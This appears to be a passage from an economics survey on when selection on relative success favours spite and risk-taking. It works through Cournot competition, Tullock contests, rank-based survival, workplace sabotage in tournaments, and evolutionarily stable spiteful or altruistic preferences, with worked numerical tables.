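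Morgan and Steiglitz simulated the hawk–dove game, a version of chicken, with 1,000 agents. Two doves share a resource worth 0.4, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and a fight between two hawks takes 0.6 from their combined payoff. After each contest, the agent with the lower score may switch to the other's strategy. Whether a run began with 100 hawks or 900, the number of hawks settled near 667 when α was 0 and near 815 when α was 0.1, and every agent became a hawk when α was 0.2 or 0.4. The average payoff is about 0.07 with 667 hawks but −0.1 with 1,000.

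An α of 0.2 corresponds to groups of six, so competition can ruin everybody even when it isn't strictly one against one. However, Morgan and Steiglitz think α is probably small in nature, where an animal's success also depends on how it fares against the rest of the population. Their simulations show what happens at a given α, but they don't show that any real population has an α as large as 0.2.

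### Choosing whom to meet

In Fulker and colleagues' model, the agents' choice of partners has a similar effect. In the main simulations, each of 50 agents visits one other agent per round. When two restrained agents meet, each earns 1. A spiteful agent gives up c to reduce its partner's earnings by b, where b and c add up to 1, so against a restrained agent it earns b and its partner earns c. Two spiteful agents earn nothing.

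Agents become more likely to revisit partners with whom they earned more, and they occasionally copy an agent whose average payoff per meeting is higher than their own. All agents learn to visit restrained agents. Spiteful agents then receive few visitors and are rarely harmed, while restrained agents cannot turn spiteful visitors away. If b is 0.9, a spiteful agent that meets only restrained ones averages 0.9. A restrained agent averages less than that if more than one in nine of its meetings is with a spiteful visitor.

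In a simplified version of the model, a single spiteful agent can take over if 3b − c > 2, which means the damage must be more than three times the cost. If 50 agents all met each other equally often, the damage would have to be more than 49 times the cost. Once spite has taken over, no restrained agents are left to visit, and everyone earns 0.

This result depends heavily on how agents measure success. When they copied whoever had the highest total payoff instead of the highest average per meeting, spite quickly died out, because restrained agents had many more meetings. A trader who lives on total income would likewise lose by driving customers away. Spite also failed to take over when agents' memories of past payoffs faded by only 0.1 per cent per round instead of 1 per cent, because the agents were slower to stop visiting partners who had turned spiteful.

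### Few rivals in a crowded world

A large population can therefore contain contests in which only a few agents benefit from a victim's loss, or in which an agent need only outdo its immediate opponent. Partner choice can also let harmful agents avoid each other. None of these requires a small total population, but each works only if what an agent loses by doing harm doesn't count against it elsewhere. For example, a state in a world of 200 states might compete with one neighbour for a border region. If its survival depends entirely on that contest, it is effectively in a population of two, and doing any damage greater than its own loss improves its position. If only a tenth of the competition it faces is with that neighbour, the effective population size, n/a, is 20, and the damage must be more than 19 times its own loss.

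## What happens when a few firms or contestants are selected on relative success?

Milton Friedman argued that competition eliminates firms that fail to maximize profit. This gave economists a reason to expect no spite among surviving firms, and to treat them as profit maximizers even if their managers never calculate anything. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that the argument can fail when firms have market power, meaning each is large enough to move the price. Such a firm can give up some profit, and with it some of its chance of survival, but hurt its profit-maximizing competitors more, so that it becomes more likely to survive than they are.

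Take two firms that sell the same product and have no costs. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 120 minus their total output. (Economists call a market in which a few firms choose quantities a Cournot oligopoly.)

| Output of A | Output of B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 1,200 | 800 |
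| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 900 | 1,800 |

The firms would do best by agreeing to produce 30 each, but either could then earn more by expanding. At 40 each, neither can raise its own profit by changing only its own output, so this is the Nash equilibrium. If A then expands to 60, its profit falls by 400 and B's falls by 800, so A earns less than before but more than B.

B can close the gap by also producing 60, which drives the price down to zero, the firms' cost. Neither firm can then gain a lead. If A cuts back to 30, it earns 900 instead of nothing, but B earns 1,800. When one firm produces 60 and the other produces q, the second firm's profit minus the first's is −(q − 60)², which is negative for every q except 60. Producing 60 is therefore a finite-population ESS, even though both firms earn nothing and either could make money by producing less.

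### Why more firms don't stop the harm

In the earlier examples, an agent that gave up 1 unit to destroy 3 of a rival's no longer gained a relative advantage once there were four agents. Here the ratio between the two losses is not fixed. A firm at the Nash equilibrium has already chosen its most profitable output, so a small change costs it almost no profit. If A expands its output from 40 to 41, its profit falls by 1 and B's falls by 40. The extra output also lowers the price for every rival, so adding rivals does not dilute the damage as it does when an agent harms only one victim.

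The firms therefore keep expanding until the price falls to cost, however many of them there are. Their number affects how much profit they give up by doing so.

| Firms | Price at Nash equilibrium | Profit per firm at Nash equilibrium | Price at the ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 900 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 119 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0 |

Selection on relative profit eliminates the large profits that two or three firms would otherwise make, but it has little effect on profits among a hundred firms, because ordinary competition has already brought the price close to cost.

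### Copying the most profitable firm

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that firms can reach this outcome without anyone aiming at it. (Economists call an outcome "Walrasian" when firms treat the price as given.) In his model, each firm copies the output that earned the most profit in the last period, but occasionally experiments with another. When experiments are rare, the firms spend almost all their time at the output where price equals cost.

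The proof depends on what can happen when a single firm experiments. Suppose three firms face the same demand as before and each produces 30, earning 900. One happens to try 40. The price falls from 30 to 20, and the experimenter earns 800 while the others earn 600. Its profit has dropped, but the others see only that it did better than they did, so they copy it. All three now produce 40, the price falls to zero, and so do their earnings.

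When the price is above cost, every unit sold adds to profit, so the firm with the largest output earns the most and the others raise their output to match it. When the price is below cost, every unit sold adds to the loss, so the firms copy the smallest producer instead. One firm trying the competitive output is therefore enough to move the whole industry there from any other output. Leaving is harder, because a firm that departs from the competitive output alone earns less than its rivals and goes back to copying them.

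Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2005), in *The evolutionary stability of perfectly competitive behavior*, point out that this remains true even if the experimenting firm works out its best reply. Against two rivals producing 40 each, its best reply is 20, which raises the price to 20 and earns it 400. Its rivals earn 800 each, so it copies them next period and everyone earns zero again. They also show that the expected wait for the competitive outcome grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the chance that a firm experiments in a given period. If firms experiment half as often, the industry takes about twice as long to reach that outcome. Adding firms does not change this proportionality.

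### Acting as if one were small

A firm that produces the competitive output behaves as if it were too small to affect the price. Alós-Ferrer and Ania found that the same behaviour succeeds in a much wider class of games, where an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the total, or a similar aggregate, of everyone's actions. They call an action "aggregate-taking" if, when everyone chooses it, it would be each agent's best choice assuming the aggregate stayed fixed.

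The main result is that every aggregate-taking action is a finite-population ESS if raising one's own action becomes less attractive as the total rises. For example, extra output is worth less to a firm when total output is already high.

Suppose everyone uses the aggregate-taking action and one agent switches to a larger one. By definition, the switch would bring no gain if the total stayed the same. But the switch raises the total, which makes larger actions even less attractive. All agents face this new total, so the rivals, who kept the smaller action, do at least as well as the agent that switched. If an agent switches to a smaller action instead, the total falls and the same argument applies in reverse.

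An aggregate-taking action also does at least as well as any alternative no matter how many agents have switched to that alternative. Many of the harmful strategies described earlier, by contrast, gain only while they are rare or only once they are common. When the condition is reversed, so that a higher total makes raising one's own action more attractive, any ESS must still be aggregate-taking, but an aggregate-taking action need not be an ESS. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) independently extended Vega-Redondo's theorem to the same kind of game.

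A shared resource is one example. Suppose two fishers work the same lake, each day of fishing costs 1, and each day's catch is worth 121 minus the total number of days the two fish. The payoffs are then the same as in the duopoly. At the Nash equilibrium, each fishes for 40 days and gains 1,600. This is already more fishing than would maximize their combined gain. Selection on relative gains raises fishing to 60 days each, where the catch only covers its cost. Alós-Ferrer and Ania explain that selfish users ignore the harm they do to others, and that aggregate-taking users also ignore the harm they do to themselves.

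Like the holdouts in the public-goods game, these agents need not bear their rivals any ill will. A manager who naively takes the price as given gains on rivals only because the firm is in fact large enough to affect the price. If it weren't, its expansion wouldn't harm them.

### Contests for a prize

Lobbying, litigation and war differ from markets in that the competitors spend resources to win something that only one of them can have. The usual model of such a contest comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. N contestants compete for a prize worth V, and contestant i, who spends xᵢ, wins with probability

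xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + … + x_Nʳ).

The parameter r describes the returns to spending. If r is 1, a contestant that spends twice as much as its rival is twice as likely to win. If r is 2, it is four times as likely. Every contestant loses what it spends, whether or not it wins.

An aggregate-taking contestant treats the sum in the denominator as fixed and spends until one more unit raises its expected winnings by one unit. When everyone does this, each spends rV/N. A contestant that maximizes its absolute payoff also accounts for the fact that its own spending raises the denominator, which multiplies the return by (N − 1)/N. It spends rV(N − 1)/N², the Nash equilibrium amount. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003) showed in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* that the evolutionarily stable amount is the aggregate-taking one, rV/N. With a prize of 100 and r equal to 1, the stable and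 Nash amounts compare as follows.

| Contestants | Each spends (Nash) | Total (Nash) | Each spends (ESS) | Total (ESS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

At the Nash equilibrium, two contestants each spend 25 and can expect to gain 25. If one doubles its spending to 50, its chance of winning rises to two thirds. Its expected gain falls to 16.7, but its rival's falls further, to 8.3. Once both spend 50, neither can expect to gain anything. With ten contestants, selection raises each one's spending only from 9 to 10, but each could expect to gain only 1 at the Nash equilibrium.

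Contestants always spend N/(N − 1) times as much under the ESS as at the Nash equilibrium. Gu and colleagues found that this ratio also holds when contestants do not know how many others will take part. In their model, N is the number of potential contestants, each of whom takes part with some fixed probability. Uncertainty about the number of rivals therefore does not weaken the effect, as long as there are few potential rivals.

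### Spending more than the prize is worth

Total spending at the ESS is rV, which exceeds the value of the prize when r is greater than 1. Economists call this overdissipation. It cannot happen on average at a Nash equilibrium, because a contestant that expects to lose money would do better by spending nothing.

Suppose r is 1.5 and two contestants compete for a prize of 100. At the ESS, each spends 75, wins half the time and loses 25 on average. A contestant that drops out raises its payoff from −25 to 0, but its rival then wins for certain and gains 25, so selection on relative payoff favours the rival.

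The ESS stops existing when r exceeds N/(N − 1), because a contestant can then get ahead of the others by dropping out. If one of N contestants drops out, each of the others expects V/(N − 1) − rV/N, which is negative when r is above that limit. The limit is 2 with two contestants, 1.5 with three and about 1.11 with ten, so total spending at such an ESS on a prize of 100 is at most 200, 150 and about 111 respectively.

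Beyond that limit, contestants have to randomize. *Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger 2019) works out the extreme case, in which the highest spender always wins. With two contestants and a prize of 100, each picks an amount at random between 0 and 100 in the Nash equilibrium, while under the ESS the range is 0 to 200. Under the ESS, they spend 200 between them on average, and a contestant sometimes spends more than the prize is worth.

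Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, doubts that imitation would sustain this, because contestants would have to keep taking part when they could do better by staying out. The objection is strong where people can see their losses and leave, but it applies only when r is above 1, because otherwise contestants at the ESS at least break even. When Gu and colleagues made entry voluntary but costly, selection on relative payoff still left contestants at least as likely to enter as at the Nash equilibrium. Total spending, including the cost of entry, could then exceed the prize even when r was below 1.

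Leininger objects to the word "overdissipation". Suppose that the losers of a contest have to supply the prize, each paying V/(N − 1) to the winner. The difference between winning and losing is then NV/(N − 1) rather than V. With two contestants and a prize of 100, that difference is 200, and a contestant that cares only about its absolute payoff would spend 50, the same as at the ESS when a prize of 100 comes from outside. Leininger argues that every prize in nature comes out of a common stock, so the true stake is NV/(N − 1), and spending at the ESS never exceeds it.

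The equivalence is exact, so heavy spending doesn't by itself show spite. Two states that each risk losing a province worth 100 to the other may spend as much out of self-interest as two spiteful states would spend on unclaimed land. The spending is still wasteful even when it is self-interested. If the prize is new, as a patent is, two contestants that spend 75 each use up 150 to gain 100. If the prize only passes from loser to winner, the two together gain nothing and lose everything they spend.

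### Rivals with different costs

Vega-Redondo's theorem assumes that all firms have the same costs. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2008) showed that the theorem fails if one firm has even a slight advantage in fixed costs. If firms can adjust their output in small enough steps, every outcome in which they all produce the same amount will then recur in the long run.

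Suppose three firms produce 40 each at a price of zero, and one of them receives a bonus of 50 whatever it does. If the favoured firm cuts its output to 39, the price rises to 1. It earns 89 including the bonus, while the others earn 40. Unaware of the bonus, the others conclude that 39 is the better output and copy it. The price rises to 3 and all three firms earn more. Further small cuts can take output below the Nash level of 30 each in the same way. In simulations where firms experimented 10 or 20 per cent of the time, Apesteguia and colleagues found that such a bonus raised industry profits by more than 35 per cent, not counting the bonus.

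This is a serious limit on the theorem, since real competitors are rarely identical. But it concerns firms that copy indiscriminately. Apesteguia and colleagues cite a model by Tanaka in which firms have different costs and copy only firms like themselves, and there the price still falls to cost. (In their own laboratory markets, too, the bonus made no significant difference to output.)

A fixed bonus also doesn't affect a firm that deliberately maximizes relative profit, since it adds the same amount to the gap between the firms whatever they produce. Differences in unit cost do affect such firms, but they don't eliminate spite. In the opening duopoly, suppose B pays 20 for each unit it makes while A still pays nothing. If both maximize relative profit, A produces 60, B produces 50, and the price is 10. A earns 600 and B loses 500. B could break even by producing 40, but A would then earn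 1,200, and B prefers trailing by 1,100 to trailing by 1,200. It is unclear whether selection would produce a firm like B, because imitation and relative payoff maximization no longer lead to the same outcome once competitors differ.

### Games in which relative and absolute success agree

In some games, selection on relative success leads to the same behavior as each player maximizing its own payoff. *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* (Ania, 2005) identifies two kinds of game in which the finite-population ESS and the symmetric Nash equilibria coincide. In the first, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Whatever a player gives up goes to its rivals, so it can't get ahead by sacrificing some of its own payoff. In the second, a change of strategy always affects the player who makes it more than anyone else, so a player that hurts itself to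 hurt its rivals falls behind them.

Guse, Hehenkamp and Possajennikov (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Nash and Evolutionary Equilibrium in Finite Populations*, extend this to games that mix the two features. They also show why Nash and evolutionary equilibria rarely coincide. If players can adjust their actions smoothly, an isolated Nash equilibrium in the interior of their range can be an ESS only if a small change by one player has no first-order effect on the others' payoffs. Otherwise a player can harm the others with a small change that barely lowers its own payoff, as the firm did when it expanded from 40 to 41.

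The Nash equilibrium and the ESS can coincide when firms compete on price. Suppose that buyers all go to the cheapest seller and that every firm has the same constant cost per unit. Self-interested firms undercut each other until the price equals cost, and this is also the ESS because no profit is left for spite to destroy.

If the cost per unit rises with output, spite has some room again, but it can only choose among Nash equilibria. Ania works through a market with two firms in which buyers demand 10 − p units at price p, and producing q units costs q²/2. Any common price from 2 to about 4.29 is a Nash equilibrium, but only 3.33 is an ESS. At a price of 4, each firm earns 7.5. A firm that undercuts to 3.9 earns only 5.2, but it takes all the customers and leaves its rival with nothing. At a price of 3, each earns about 4.4, and a firm can get ahead by raising its price and selling nothing.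 Its rival must then serve the whole market at a loss of 3.5. (The model assumes that a firm has to meet all the demand at its price.)

The outcome can still be poor when the ESS is also a Nash equilibrium. In a game that Ania and Alós-Ferrer both use, a group's output depends on the lowest effort any member makes. Suppose that each member receives three times that lowest effort, minus its own effort. If everyone contributes 10, each gains 20, and no one can do better by changing alone. Any other common level of effort is also a Nash equilibrium. But if one member drops to zero, it gets 0 while the others get −10. Its own payoff falls by 20 and each of the others' falls by 30, so it ends up ahead of them. Zero effort is therefore the only ESS for any group size, even though the members had no conflict of interest to begin with.

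### When outsiders benefit

In the opening duopoly, moving from the Nash equilibrium to the ESS lowers the two firms' combined profit by 3,200. It also raises consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, from 3,200 to 7,200. Society as a whole is 800 better off, and a competition authority would welcome the firms' behavior.

The benefit arises because the firms hurt each other by producing more of something other people want. Selection is less favorable to buyers when firms with rising costs compete on price, because it then rules out the lowest equilibrium prices as well as the highest. No customers gain from the two fishers' rivalry, because the fishers deplete the lake and catch less in total. Contestants who lobby for a monopoly or fight over a province typically spend their resources on things that are useless or harmful to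 everyone else.

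## What changes when survival depends on share or rank?

The rule b > (N − 1)c holds for agents of equal strength, but states, firms and animals are rarely equal. Suppose that an agent's chance of prevailing equals its share s of the total strength T, as in a Tullock contest with r equal to 1. If the agent gives up c units of strength to destroy b units of a rival's, its share changes from s to

(sT − c) / (T − b − c),

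which is larger than s when

s(b + c) > c.

The attack removes b + c units from the total. An agent with share s keeps that share if it loses exactly s(b + c) units, so its share rises if it loses less.

Suppose three agents have strengths of 40, 40 and 20. One of the two strong agents gives up 2 units of strength to destroy 6 of the other strong agent's.

| | Strength before | Chance before | Strength after | Chance after |
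|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 40 | 40% | 38 | 41.3% |
| Victim | 40 | 40% | 34 | 37.0% |
| Bystander | 20 | 20% | 20 | 21.7% |

At these rates, an attack raises the chance of survival for any agent with more than a quarter of the total strength, since 2/(6 + 2) = 1/4. The agent with 20 units has less than that, so the same attack would lower its chance to 19.6 per cent. Its relative payoff would still rise, because it would lose 2 units while its rivals lost an average of 3. When agents are unequal, an attack can therefore improve an agent's position relative to the average while lowering its chance of survival.

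An agent with 40 units and ten rivals of 40 each would also lose by attacking, as its chance would fall from 9.1 to 8.8 per cent. If all N agents are equal, s is 1/N and the condition is again b > (N − 1)c. In general, 1/s replaces N. An agent with 40 per cent of all strength gains if the damage is more than 1.5 times its own loss, whether the other 60 per cent belongs to two rivals or to sixty. With sixty rivals, using the number of agents instead would suggest a threshold of 60 times. The threshold depends on how concentrated strength is, so one very large state among many small ones can still gain by doing harm.

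### The bystander's gain

In the example, the attacker gains 1.3 percentage points and the bystander gains 1.7. The attacker would gain more than the bystander only if its share exceeded the bystander's by more than c/(b + c), which is 25 percentage points here.

The victim still has more than a quarter of the total strength, so it gains by striking back at the same rates. Striking back raises its chance from 37.0 to 38.1 per cent and leaves the two strong agents with 32 units each and the bystander with 20. Each attack helped the agent that made it, but both strong agents are now below their original 40 per cent. The bystander has risen to 23.8 per cent. After another such exchange, it has 29 per cent and would gain by attacking too.

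The strong agent could have attacked the weak one instead. Its chance would have risen by the same amount, because the share condition doesn't depend on whose strength the attack destroys. The weak agent would also have had nothing to gain by retaliating. This changes when the strongest competitor's advantage is more than proportional to its strength.

### From share to rank

In a Tullock contest, a higher r gives the strongest competitor a larger advantage. The table shows the attacker's chance in the same example.

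| Returns to strength | No attack | Attack on equal rival | Attack on weak rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 40.0% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| r = 2 | 44.4% | 48.1% | 44.6% |
| r = 5 | 49.2% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| Strongest always wins | 50% | 100% | 0% |

When only the top-ranked agent survives, an agent wins by attacking the equal rival and loses by attacking the weak one. An agent that trails a single leader by d units, and is well ahead of everyone else, can overtake the leader by attacking it if the leader's loss exceeds the attacker's own by more than d (b − c > d). This condition does not depend on the number of weaker competitors, so the top two agents in a crowded field may have as much reason to harm each other as if they were alone.

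Shubik studied a three-way duel, or "truel", in 1954 and noted that the best shot may not be the most likely to survive, because the other two aim at the best shot first. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* examines a version in which chance decides who shoots next. At its only Nash equilibrium, each player aims at the stronger of its two opponents. If the players hit their targets 100, 80 and 50 per cent of the time, their chances of survival are 29, 35 and 36 per cent, so the worst shot is the most likely to survive. This isn't always so, as *Distribution of winners in truel games* also shows. If the worst shot hits only 30 per cent of the time and the others' accuracy is unchanged, the chances are 37, 38 and 25 per cent.

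### Sabotage in tournaments

Economists call a contest for rank a tournament, and their standard example is promotion at work. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) analyses firms that reward workers by comparing them with one another. It defines sabotage as any costly action by one worker that harms another's output.

A worker gains from sabotage if the increase in their chance of promotion, multiplied by the pay gap between winner and loser, exceeds the cost. Suppose that withholding information from a colleague costs a worker 3 and raises their chance of promotion by 4 percentage points. With a pay gap of 100, this is worth 4, so the worker does it. With a gap of 50, it is worth only 2, so the worker doesn't. Lazear concluded that some narrowing of pay differences is efficient among workers whom a firm compares with each other, because it reduces uncooperative behaviour.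 But a smaller gap also gives workers less reason to work hard. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009) confirmed in a laboratory experiment that effort and sabotage both increase with the gap. Participants sabotaged less when the experimenters called it sabotage.

Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, review this literature and find that most sabotage targets the most capable competitor. If a contestant expects one rival to beat all the others, harming anyone else cannot change whether the contestant wins. They cite an experiment with three-person contests in which players who led at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage, and players worked less in the early rounds because they expected this. In judo championships, too, higher-ranked competitors were more often targeted with illegal blocking moves.

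Contestants may sabotage rivals other than the leader. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe models in which contestants harm weak rivals to eliminate them early, or in which the strongest of four semi-finalists sabotages the stronger player in the other semi-final to get an easier final. Making competitors more equal does not necessarily reduce sabotage. In some British horse races, the strongest horses carry extra weight, which makes them less likely to win. Jockeys in those races are more likely to obstruct other horses.

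Sabotage can also make rank a poor guide to ability. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* finds that winner-take-all tournaments often equalize the contestants' chances of promotion. Offering several prizes can help select the best performers because it redirects sabotage towards weaker opponents.

Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage from "nastiness" because a saboteur expects a material benefit, such as a promotion. They also cite an experiment in which participants sabotaged one another once they learned how they ranked, even though their wage was fixed, so some people seem to value rank itself.

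### Taking risks instead of doing harm

An agent can also rise in rank by gambling. Suppose an agent with 90 units of strength faces a rival with 92, and the stronger takes everything. If the agent gives up 1 unit to destroy 5 of the rival's, it leads by 89 to 87. Against ten rivals with 92 units each, one such attack is useless, because nine of them remain ahead. Now suppose the agent can take a gamble that leaves it with 100 units three times in ten and 50 otherwise. The gamble lowers its average strength to 65 but gives it a 30 per cent chance of winning, however many such rivals there are. Because the gamble destroys none of the rivals' strength, competition for rank here produces risk-taking rather than spite.

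In *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) asked when selection favours such gambles. In their main model, a very large population splits at random into groups of m. Each individual inherits a preference for a particular lottery, and the individual with the best result in each group has m offspring while the others have none. Three of their lotteries have an average result of 1.

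| Lottery | Possible results |
|---|---|
| Safe | Always 1 |
| Frequent win | 1.5 two times in three, otherwise 0 |
| Rare win | 2.5 one time in three, otherwise 0.25 |

In groups of two, the frequent win beats the safe lottery two times in three, but the safe lottery beats the rare win equally often. Selection in pairs therefore favours whichever lottery comes out ahead more often, which may be the riskier or the safer one. (The rare win also beats the frequent win five times in nine, so the three lotteries form a rock-paper-scissors pattern.)

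Selection favours long shots in larger groups. If the population contains only the safe lottery and the rare win, the safe lottery takes over in groups of two or three, the two coexist in groups of four, and the rare win takes over in groups of five or more. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in sufficiently large groups, selection favours the lottery with the best chance of the very highest results, even if its average is poor. As the number of equal rivals grows, an extreme gamble becomes more advantageous and harming a single rival becomes less so. In a contest among two or three powers, there is therefore more reason to expect harm than reckless gambles.

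The result is weaker when the whole population competes in a single contest and the winner's offspring make up the next generation. In one of Dekel and Scotchmer's examples, one lottery gives 1 or 2 with equal probability and the other gives 0 or 2. When the population competes in many separate groups, the lottery that never gives 0 takes over. In a single large contest, somebody almost always draws a 2, and chance decides the winner among those who did. Occasional mutations then make the population alternate between the two lotteries, and it spends about half its time with each. In such a contest, selection reliably favours one lottery over another only if its maximum is higher.

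Dekel and Scotchmer suggest that such contests among ancestral males might explain why men take more risks than women. In one study they cite, only about 9 per cent of male elephant seals ever bred. But they call the evidence they found "at best indirect", and it doesn't separate inherited attitudes from learned ones.

An agent's position also affects which risks are worth taking. In a paper on risk-taking in contests, Rtischev describes a lesson from sailing that a trailing boat should leave the leader's course even if it expects the new course to take longer. It would probably stay behind on the same course, but a different wind might carry it past the leader. He cites a model by Aron and Lazear in which a firm that trails in one market leaves to develop a risky substitute, and the leader then switches to the substitute too.

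### Growing faster than a rival

Investors face a similar choice if they care about their share of total wealth. *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2018) compares this aim with maximizing one's own wealth over the long run. The Kelly criterion is to divide one's wealth between assets so that it grows fastest in the long run. In the paper's example, a risky asset either doubles or halves in each period with equal probability, and a safe one keeps its value. Putting everything into the risky asset gives the highest average gain over one period, 25 per cent, but the doublings and halvings cancel out over time. Under the Kelly criterion, an investor puts half into the risky asset, and wealth grows by about 6.1 per cent per period in the long run.

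Lo and colleagues consider two investors. One chooses how to divide its wealth between assets to maximize its expected share of their combined wealth, while the other's division stays fixed. If the other investor follows the Kelly criterion, the best reply is to follow it too, whatever their starting wealth. If the other takes slightly more risk than that, the best reply depends on who is richer. When the other puts 70 per cent of its wealth into the risky asset, the model gives the following best replies for a single period.

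| Investor's starting share of total wealth | Best fraction to put at risk |
|---|---|
| 80% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% |

If the rival takes too much risk, the poorer investor does best to be cautious. When the risky asset falls, the rival loses heavily and total wealth shrinks, so whatever the poorer investor has kept makes up a larger share of it. The richer investor has more to lose if the rival succeeds, so it protects its lead by moving part of the way towards the rival's choice, much as the leading firm follows the firm that leaves its market. If the rival is too cautious, the poorer investor takes more risk than the Kelly criterion recommends and the richer one takes less.

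Here a concern for relative wealth changes how much risk an investor takes but does not lead to any harm, because neither investor can reduce the other's wealth. Putting 20 per cent at risk is the poorer investor's best choice for a single period, but in the long run its wealth then grows by only 3.9 per cent per period, while the rival's grows by 5.1 per cent. If both keep the same divisions indefinitely, the poorer investor's share shrinks towards zero. If it instead put anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent at risk, its wealth would grow faster than the rival's, and it would eventually hold almost all the wealth.

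## Does selection also favour wanting others to do worse?

Selection can favour harmful behaviour without producing a wish to harm, as it did among the firms that copied their most profitable competitor. To find out when it would also produce that wish, economists use the "indirect evolutionary approach", which Güth and Yaari proposed in 1992. In most of the earlier models, selection acted directly on what agents did. In the indirect approach, each agent inherits preferences and picks the action that best satisfies them, given what it expects its rival to do. The two agents' actions determine their absolute payoffs, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common.

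What an agent tries to maximize can thus differ from the payoff that selection acts on. Selection may not remove this difference when rivals know what the agent wants and respond to it. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, a survey by Alger and Weibull (2018), confirms that selection does remove it for decisions in which nobody else's choices matter, because an agent that cares only about its own payoff then gets a higher one.

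### Getting one's way by being ready to lose

Take the game of chicken again, this time with payoffs from Alger and Weibull's survey (the agent's own first).

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Agent goes straight | 4, 0 | −1, −1 |

If both agents are self-interested and nothing distinguishes them, each goes straight two thirds of the time and earns 0.67 on average. Now suppose one agent is spiteful, meaning that it subtracts a fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. If the rival goes straight, going straight as well lowers the spiteful agent's payoff by 1 (from 0 to −1) but lowers the rival's by 5 (from 4 to −1). If the fraction is more than a fifth, the spiteful agent therefore goes straight whatever the rival does. A self-interested rival that knows this will swerve, since 0 is better than −1. The spiteful agent then gets 4 without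 having to do the harm it was willing to do.

A self-interested agent cannot get the same result with a threat, because its rival knows it would rather swerve than crash. The spiteful agent has an advantage because it wants the rival's loss for its own sake, which commits it to a course that would otherwise be irrational. Alger and Weibull connect such results to Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation about the strategic value of commitment.

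In most of the earlier examples, an agent that harmed others gave up some of its own payoff and gained only relative to them. Here spite raises the agent's absolute payoff from 0.67 to 4, so the size of the population doesn't matter. The first spiteful agent among a million would earn six times as much as the others.

Spite does not take over completely in this game, because two spiteful agents crash and get −1 each, while a self-interested agent that meets a spiteful one gets 0. According to Alger and Weibull, who draw on a 1995 model by Banerjee and Weibull, the two types earn the same when 10 out of 13 agents always go straight. By then everyone averages only 0.15, much less than before spite spread, although the first spiteful agents earned a lot.

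### When spite is stable and when altruism is

A spiteful preference pays only if rivals respond to it by giving way. Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, studied a game in which the response can go in either direction. An agent that puts in effort x, while its rival puts in y, gets

x(m + ky − x),

where m is a positive number and k measures how the rival's effort affects the return on the agent's own. If k is negative, the two get in each other's way, like fishers on the same lake. If k is positive, each makes the other more productive, like partners in a business.

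Let w be the weight that an agent puts on its rival's payoff, so that it maximizes its own payoff plus w times the rival's. A weight of 0 means self-interest, a positive weight means altruism and a negative one means spite. A maximizer of relative payoff has a weight of −1. Bester and Güth allowed only weights of zero or more, and found altruism to be stable when k is positive. Bolle and Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, removed the restriction. In a very large population whose members know each other's preferences, the stable weight is

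w = k / (2 − k),

which is negative whenever k is.

*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) works through a fishing example in which m is 10 and k is −½. These values give a stable weight of −1/5. The table adds this case to Alger's example of a newcomer with a weight of −½.

| Weights (agent, rival) | Agent's effort | Rival's effort | Agent's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
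| 0, 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| −1/5, 0 | 4.21 | 3.95 | 16.07 | 15.58 |
| −1/2, 0 | 4.52 | 3.87 | 16.02 | 14.98 |
| −1/5, −1/5 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 15.63 | 15.63 |

The spiteful fisher catches more than would maximise its own payoff if the rival's effort were fixed. But the rival knows the lake will be emptier, so it fishes less, which leaves the spiteful fisher with slightly more than 16. The rest of a large population mostly meet each other and earn 16, so spite spreads. Once everybody has a weight of −1/5, each earns 15.63. An agent that returned to self-interest would earn only 15.58, because it would then fish less in response to its spiteful rivals.

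When k is +½, selection favours altruism by the same reasoning. Two self-interested partners each put in 6.67 and earn 44.44. The stable weight is +1/3, and an altruist with this weight puts in 7.27. Its self-interested partner responds by increasing its own input to 6.82, which raises the altruist's payoff to 44.63. The partner earns even more, 46.49, but altruism still spreads in a large population because the altruist's competitors are mostly self-interested agents who meet each other and earn 44.44. When all are altruists, each earns 46.88.

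Alger reports that this pattern holds for a wide range of games with smoothly adjustable actions, as long as preferences take this form. Spite is stable where more effort by one agent makes effort less worthwhile for the other (strategic substitutes), and altruism is stable where it makes effort more worthwhile (strategic complements). We should therefore expect spite among agents that compete for the same resource or can free-ride on one another, and altruism among agents whose efforts reinforce one another. Alger also describes a result by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, who showed that pure self-interest is generally unstable in such games when preferences are visible.

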